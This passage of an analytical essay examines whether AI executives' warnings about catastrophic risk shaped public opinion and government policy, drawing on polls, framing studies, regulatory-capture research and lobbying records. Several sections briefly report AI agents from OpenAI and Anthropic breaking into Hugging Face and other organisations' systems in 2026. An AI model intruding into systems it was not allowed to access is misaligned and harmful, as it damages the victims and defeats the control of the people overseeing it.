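Many of the critics were concerned about institutions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct their argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms of today's AI. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

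Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. They argue that the product attracted the money, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. They think executives are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, and they point out that tobacco and energy executives used the same prominence to play risks down. They also find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Sundar Pichai called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Among politicians, Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's order covered bias and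 fraud as well as frontier models.

They answer the second premise by arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, since a warning about one danger can lead people to think about others. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is hardly neutral. The reply about ChatGPT is still convincing on investment, but less convincing on where governments directed their attention. The warnings helped redirect Britain's taskforce, but they mainly displaced a plan for economic growth, and there is little sign that they displaced work on discrimination.

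The charge is hardest to settle when it concerns recruitment and funding. Bristow and colleagues describe critics who say that researchers worried about extinction are better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential jobs. Swoboda and colleagues answer that funding for AI ethics organisations has continued. Warnings about extinction therefore did not end that funding, but it might have grown faster without them.

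### Does it matter who gives the warning?

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups of liberals and conservatives who used dials to register their reactions to a script. In July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three men with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and the new script was much more persuasive. This comparison is rough, since a clean test would give randomly chosen groups the same warning under the name of a chief executive, a scientist or a politician.

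So a real incident seems to have worked better than an executive's statement. However, the firm had also changed other parts of the script, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to measure the difference precisely. The July groups supported six proposed measures, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, a leader who frightens people will win few new supporters for such rules, because most people already want them. The firm also tested an optimistic script, but participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

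Scientists may not be much better messengers. Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Still, messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026).

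Executives' statements provoke strong reactions, but the evidence doesn't show how much they change minds. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to questions about AI from 1,087 American adults. One question quoted Amodei's forecast of job losses, attributing it only to "an AI executive", and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. The study had no comparison group that hadn't heard the forecast, so many of these respondents may have already felt that way.

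The subject of a warning also affects how compelling people find it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and extinction ranked last overall. The researchers probably hoped for a different result, since extinction warnings had moved them to act. However, the method only ranks messages against one another, and even the lowest-ranked one may persuade people. If the ranking is right, voters were likely to find Amodei's forecast of job losses more compelling than his warnings about loss of control.

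### The race with China

Public support for racing to lead in AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question the following June, 43% called it extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The scales differ, so these figures don't show a decline. When Change Research made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

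RAND concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of the AI race, but that agreement doesn't show that the White House or the industry persuaded anyone. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from rivalry with China in general rather than from AI specifically.

America's New Majority Project, a political group, polled people before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. The poll had no control group, so part of the rise could come from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted.

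### The words lawmakers use

In *How advocates for safer and equitable AI are losing the framing war*, Stone (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, compared 300,000 words of talk about AI from the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of the sample came from committee hearings, and he used social media comments on political proceedings to represent the public. He sorted the metaphors in the sample into 22 "narrative frames", each of which implies who is acting and what success would look like.

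| Speakers | Most common frames |
|---|---|
| Companies | Race |
| Civil servants | Journey |
| Political leaders in government | Building, journey, war |
| Legislators | War, journey, machine |
| Campaigners and academics | War, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| The public | War, myth, machine, transaction |

Calling AI development a race implies that everyone wants to win and that the contest has already started. People then see rules as a way to make the winner act responsibly, and nobody asks whether to compete at all. Campaigners and academics often used the language of war but did not agree on who the enemy was. Stone argues that the public therefore assumes the enemy is a foreign state, usually China, and ends up supporting American companies as national champions.

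That last step is speculative, because counting metaphors can't show how listeners reason. The counts also give little sign that legislators copied the companies, since race was not among the frames legislators used most. The same metaphor can also support opposite policies. In one of Stone's examples of the race frame, Amodei argues for regulation, telling senators that, as companies race to be first, testing and auditing should happen "at regular checkpoints".

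Governments were also using some of the industry's vocabulary before the statements of 2023. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also cite Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which found that groups framed the issues differently and disagreed with lawmakers about how to regulate.

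These comparisons show who uses which words but not who used them first. To find out, a researcher could list distinctive phrases, date their first use by executives and by officials, and check whether executives came first more often than chance would predict. Individual cases suggest influence in both directions. Hawley borrowed Amodei's unemployment figures, but in 2025 the companies worded their proposals to match the White House's language.

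### Who believes the executives?

In November 2026, 33% of Americans told Pew they had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). Young adults are especially distrustful. In a CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34, described in TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), a majority distrusted each of nine AI leaders, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir (Euronews, 2026). About 75% distrusted Amodei, so his warnings have not earned him much trust among young adults.

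Trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped while more people used AI, according to Laughlin's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). Trust has also become more partisan. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher by May 2026 (Axios, 2026). Many people have no view of the speakers. The *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025*, conducted for the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025), found that 50% disliked Altman, 14% liked him and 36% were not sure.

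Distrust probably weakens some statements more than others. People who don't trust a chief executive have little reason to believe his promise to manage a danger. A warning about his own product has the advantage of seeming to go against his interests, unless people suspect he is advertising the product or trying to burden competitors. An executive's support for a safeguard could even turn people who distrust him against it.

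Distrust can also increase support for regulation. Slingshot Strategies quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him. People who believe the warning but distrust Musk may want stricter rules than he does.

Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. Stone cites climate research in which campaigns that used the language of war without defining victory lost support after 12 to 16 months and left people less concerned than before.

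David Sacks, by contrast, thinks the warnings have swayed the public too much. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The polls don't fit his explanation well. The best-known extinction warnings came in 2023, but Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) also found an improvement around the time of the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. Favourable views rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, and unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. A change over one month could be noise, but this one is the opposite of what Sacks's explanation implies.

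### From opinion to law

Even if leaders' statements change opinion, the law may not change. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, yet federal policy kept moving towards fewer rules, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out. Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation. In June 2025, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When voters care little about a subject, elites and institutions mostly decide policy, and politicians can ignore the majority with few consequences.

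An industry leader can change policy without changing public opinion, as Huang did when he bargained with Trump. A survey experiment that measures a leader's effect on public opinion therefore would not show whether he influenced the law.

Public opinion can press legislators to act, but it rarely determines what a law contains. People who support "rules" could be satisfied by a disclosure law, a licence or a limit on the speed of development, so a shift in opinion is better evidence that leaders' statements drew attention to an issue than that they shaped the design of a law. Opinion has more influence when voters choose a measure directly, as they did in the November 2026 ballots on data centres.

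## How much do commercial interest and events explain instead?

Surveys of public opinion cannot show why executives make their claims, or whether officials would have acted without those claims. Many critics answer both questions with regulatory capture. They argue that executives warn of danger because doing so is profitable, and that officials end up serving the industry because they depend on its knowledge. Another explanation is that officials react to events, such as a popular new product or an AI system that breaks into a company's computers, and would have done much the same if executives had said nothing.

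### Why a warning might pay

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because rules such as licensing requirements can keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for advice, and those experts often have a commercial interest.

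Bristow and colleagues list the critics' reasons for thinking that talk of extinction is good for business. It advertises the product, since a system that could destroy humanity must be powerful. It encourages rules that large companies can survive but small ones cannot. It also brings executives into policy discussions, because frightened officials turn to the people who built the technology. And a company that asks for rules on future superintelligence can look responsible while its current products stay unregulated.

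A company that asks for burdensome rules can benefit from them even if it has to pay to comply too. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. If the start-up gives up, the large company may gain more in sales than it spends on compliance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI, accepts that heavy compliance costs could entrench the largest laboratories in this way.

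Commercial interest and sincere concern lead to different predictions:

| | If commercial interest drives the warnings | If sincere concern drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Private lobbying | Companies ask for less than their leaders do in public | Companies ask for the same |
| Costly rules | Leaders back rules that they already meet or that hurt rivals more | Leaders also back rules that hurt their own company most |
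| Timing | Warnings cluster around fundraising and share listings | Warnings follow evidence of danger, even when the speaker has nothing to sell |
| Other large companies | Most of them join in, because they would benefit too | They divide according to what their leaders believe |

The predictions don't separate the two motives perfectly. A sincere executive may accept a weaker bill in private because nothing stronger can pass. Anthropic's case is particularly hard to judge, because its founders believe the company must succeed commercially to make AI safer. Almost anything that makes money for Anthropic therefore also serves its stated mission.

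### OpenAI in Brussels

OpenAI's dealings with the European Union are the best-documented test of the prediction about private lobbying. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed what the company had been asking for in private, based on documents Perrigo had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules.

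Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. An official with direct knowledge of the discussions said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also described the company's own safety measures at length and called them "industry-leading". Several of its requests match the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023:

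| What OpenAI wanted | What the Parliament adopted |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | A separate, shorter list of duties for foundation models |
| Removal of an amendment that would make a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | No such amendment |
| Exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision or do not materially affect it |

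OpenAI also wanted companies to be able to make quick safety updates to a system without waiting for a long official assessment. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

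The documents show that OpenAI sought lighter duties, but they are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they seem. The company sent the white paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, when its best public models were much less capable, so it could have changed its mind. The two positions are also compatible, since Altman told the senators that existing models did not need a licence, and someone who sincerely thought the danger lay in future systems could have said the same in Brussels. However, the critics specifically predict that OpenAI would seek strict rules for future systems and light ones for products already on sale, so the documents still support their account somewhat.

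OpenAI's influence on the text is also uncertain. Perrigo notes that Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the same principle, that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a risky use rather than on its developers. The Parliament's text was only a negotiating position. The final Act put its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on systems as large as GPT-4, so OpenAI ended up with obligations that were not in the Commission's original proposal.

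Anthropic also asked for less in private, in its draft bill of October 2026, than its leader, Dario Amodei, did publicly in his essays. The prediction about private lobbying therefore fits both companies.

### What experts and news stories can show

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for regulatory capture across the American AI industry, which they define as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other non-profits, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone at a company that develops general-purpose AI.

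Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Experts in 7 interviews raised concerns about status, and one thought elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

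Most of the agenda-setting the experts described was not about extinction. Companies told officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, that safety and innovation conflict, or that open models drive economic growth. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said AI developers did not yet have a successful business to protect, which is no longer true of OpenAI or Anthropic. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

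A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it avoids new costs. California's SB 53 fits this suggestion well, because it largely made existing practice compulsory.

The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. The sample was also not random. Fifteen out of 17 is good evidence that agenda-setting worries people who follow AI policy closely, but it does not measure how often agenda-setting works. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time.

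Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some people who allege regulatory capture, including Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies. An investor who wants no regulation can gain by calling every proposed rule a trick by his competitors. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimise taxi deregulation.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers, then searched for them by hand in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The articles appeared around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common were attempts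 to shape the debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of laws on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition.

The total depends on the list and on what reporters consider news. Reporters are more likely to cover a company lobbying a minister than a minister ignoring a lobbyist. Birhane and colleagues searched for signs of capture and did not count how often companies lost, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their results. They call the study descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

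Their results are more informative about which arguments companies and officials use. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. Like the interviews, this supports the view that companies talk officials out of regulation. It offers much less support for the idea that companies frighten officials into regulating their competitors.

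### Lobbyists and donations

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company.

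*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the same quarter, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The 23% increase implies that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to only $4.4 million for the three companies, so POGO probably counts something extra, such as payments to outside firms.

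Anthropic's lobbying has grown especially fast. It spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $2 million on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its campaign donations are much larger. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company has given $40 million to Public First Action, part of the network that opposes Leading the Future.

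These sums do not show that the companies got what they paid for. Companies spend more when a government threatens to regulate them, and POGO notes that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. A company that sincerely wanted safety rules would hire lobbyists too. Some of the money comes from the industry's opponents. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

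The companies whose leaders warn most about AI spend less on lobbying than some other large technology companies. Between 2020 and mid-2025, Meta spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying and Amazon $84.5 million, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic, according to data compiled by Dinesh. These totals exaggerate the gap because Meta and Amazon lobby on many subjects besides AI, but they suggest that a large company can get officials' attention without predicting a catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang signed the White House accord in September 2026 alongside Amodei, although neither had joined the call for a slowdown.

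### Before the listings

When Amodei and Altman called for slower development that month, both of their companies were preparing for public share sales. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cited experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. The report argued that Jacob Coxon's resignation gave them an opportunity to present themselves as the market's cautious leaders when they needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the familiar complaint that such warnings are a distraction and pointed to military AI that already helps to kill people.

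Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. President Trump alleged a different motive, calling the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

Other critics thought industry leaders supported regulation to hold back their competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Some members of Congress suspected the same.

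A coming share sale could make an executive more or less likely to warn about AI. Investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to be dangerous, and a reputation for caution may reassure large customers. But people buy shares in AI companies because they expect growth, and a limit on progress would probably limit growth. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors before selling them shares, so some warnings would have appeared anyway.

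A slowdown could even be profitable if every competitor joined. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If both halved that spending, each would save $10 billion and neither would lose customers to the other. Amodei's plan needed an antitrust waiver partly for this reason. But a company that stayed out could take customers from those that slowed down, and Zuckerberg opposed the plan.

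The preparations for the listings, the break-in at Hugging Face and the midterm campaign all took place within a few months, so the dates do not settle the question. Anthropic's reply is still fairly persuasive, because Amodei had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier, as had Demis Hassabis, whose employer, Google, has been public since 2004. The listings might explain why the warnings became so prominent in September, but not why they began. A better test will come after the companies have sold their shares. If the listings were the main reason for the call, Amodei and Altman should then lose interest in a slowdown.

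### What capture explains badly

Some of the warnings, such as Altman's 2015 blog post and emails to Musk, came before there was anything to advertise. OpenAI later benefited from such warnings, but that is weak evidence of the original motive.

Not all warnings make good advertisements, since the possibility that a chatbot might help a terrorist does little to make its company look impressive. Swoboda and colleagues point out that some research on existential risk is about people using AI to make biological weapons, not about an all-powerful machine.

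Industry leaders have also supported measures that could hurt their own companies. Amodei, for example, attacked chip sales to China even though Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic also let in outside evaluators before any law required it to. But it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when keeping it would have become more damaging to the company, so it will act against its own interests only up to a point.

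The proposals also fit badly with a plan to crush start-ups, because Altman's licence and California's SB 53 would both largely spare small companies. An exempt start-up would avoid the $10 million compliance bill in the earlier example. A critic could reply that the rules would still apply to a start-up once it had grown into a serious rival.

Several large companies have opposed strict AI rules, which would be surprising if such rules helped incumbents in general. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and IBM argued against a licensing agency at the hearing where Altman asked for one. Critics can reply that each company wants the rules that hurt its competitors most. A licence, for example, would inconvenience Meta more than OpenAI because Meta gives away some of its models. That is plausible, but the explanation fits both support for a rule and opposition to it, so it cannot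 predict which a company will choose.

### Musk and the governors

If events explain what governments did, a similar warning should have had little effect before officials had seen anything to support it. One test is Musk's appeal to American state governors in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. He said that regulators normally act only after many bad things have happened, which would be too late with AI. He suggested that the government first set up an agency to learn about the technology and then write rules. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk expected the danger to seem abstract until people saw robots killing people in the street.

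The response was small. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed a set of AI principles in a nonbinding resolution, and Vermont set up a task force to study AI. A bill in Congress to create an advisory committee failed. Congress did set up the commission that Eric Schmidt later chaired, but it dealt with national security and competition with China.

Commercial interest cannot easily explain Musk's speech. OpenAI, which he co-chaired, was a non-profit with nothing to sell, and Tesla was selling driver-assistance software that new AI rules might have restricted.

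| | July 2017 | Spring 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Musk, almost alone among industry leaders | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with leading scientists | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| What officials had recently seen | AI victories at Go | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems |
| Commercial position | OpenAI had no product | The companies were selling access to their models | Anthropic and OpenAI were about to list their shares |
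| What governments did | Passed no binding rules | Issued an American order, created a British testing body and added a stricter tier to the EU's AI Act | Agreed a voluntary accord and drafted American bills |

Industry leaders' warnings changed less between 2017 and 2023 than governments' response to them did. In between, ChatGPT had let politicians try the technology themselves. In 2026, American officials had started to act on the agents' break-ins before Amodei published his essay. Both comparisons suggest that events influenced when governments acted more than warnings did.

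But the warnings of 2023 also had more authors, and they spoke to national governments, which have more power over AI than state governors do. Three cases are too few to separate these influences from the effect of events. Events also don't guarantee a strong response. The break-ins of 2026 were more direct evidence of danger than ChatGPT had been, but the Trump administration disliked regulation and settled for an accord with no legal penalties.

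Officials also have to decide what an event means. After AlphaGo's victories, the Chinese government saw an opportunity in AI, while Musk saw a threat. Amodei presented the attack on Hugging Face as an early sign that people might lose control of AI, though officials could have treated it as an ordinary computer crime that did little damage. Even when an event prompts officials to act, a warning can therefore affect which problem they think they are solving.

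The industry also shapes some of these events. OpenAI chose when to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems. Companies can change policy through the products they release and the accidents they cause or admit, as well as through their leaders' speeches. For example, an official who wants to regulate AI after trying ChatGPT is reacting to OpenAI's product, and not necessarily to Altman's statements.

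### Motive and effect

Evidence about a speaker's motive doesn't show whether the speech changed policy. The definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use does not include motive. An executive, whether greedy or sincere, could persuade a government to pass a good law or a bad one.

A leader's motives do not show whether his public claims influenced policy. If Altman called for AI licensing in 2023 to protect OpenAI from competition, he failed, because no government adopted it. Arthur Mensch of Mistral may have sincerely believed that heavy regulatory duties would harm Europe, but his company also gained from the exemptions it won. In the 1980s Robert Cooper of DARPA did not believe in the Japanese threat, but his warnings about it still helped him get money from Congress.

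A company's motive matters more when officials have to take its claims on trust. If it says an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, outsiders may suspect the company is advertising, and they cannot check without access to the model. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, so officials did not have to rely on OpenAI's honesty to know it had happened.
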